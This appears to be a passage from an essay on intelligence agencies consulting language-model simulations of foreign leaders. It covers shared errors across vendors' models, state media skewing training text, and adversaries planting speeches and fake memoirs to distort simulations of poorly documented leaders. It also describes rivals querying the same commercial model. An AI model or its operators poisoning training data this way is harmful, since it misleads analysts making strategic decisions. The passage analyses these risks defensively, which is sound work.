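The figures are invented, and no public study measures how far intelligence agencies' errors coincide. But using models from different vendors would probably help less than hoped, since the Chinese and American models that Haslett and colleagues tested all leaned the same way. League and Dawson suggest comparing several vendors' models, which would reveal their disagreements but not their shared errors. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call the wider problem algorithmic monoculture, a loss of the varied thinking that lets some people see what a shared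 model misses. In 1962 McCone might have been less likely to dissent if his office had consulted the same virtual Khrushchev as everyone else.

### Adversaries who write the source text

Foreign governments write much of the public text about themselves that models are trained on, often to influence their enemies. Panda and Reddie point out that states' public statements exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if others believe the threat. Officials discuss the limits of those threats in private. A model trained on the public statements may therefore portray a leader as more willing to use nuclear weapons than the leader is, even though nobody set out to deceive the model.

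League and Dawson cite research in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and others, who found that state-controlled media shapes the text available for training. When prompted in the language of a country that tightly controls its press, models gave answers more favourable to its government. The research did not concern strategic decisions, but it complicates the advice to prompt a virtual leader in the leader's own language.

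A government that knew a rival was consulting a simulation of its leader could deliberately publish speeches, commentaries and fake memoirs that made the leader seem more reckless or more patient. There is no well-documented case of a government doing this, but the general idea of writing to influence models is already public. Panda and Reddie urge nuclear strategists to write with models in mind, and they hope models will learn about de-escalation from their own article.

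Planted articles would most easily distort simulations of poorly documented leaders. A thousand of them would make little difference among the millions about an American president, but they could outnumber all the genuine writing about a militia commander. A specialist reading propaganda can discount a claim if they know where it comes from, but a simulated leader's reply mixes its sources together, so the specialist may not know what to discount.

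An adversary might be able to exploit a simulation without tampering with it. If an agency builds its virtual leader on a commercial model, the real leader's staff can question the same model and learn roughly what the agency expects. Similarly, Indian officials probably learned from American diplomatic protests how to hide their 1998 nuclear tests from US satellites.
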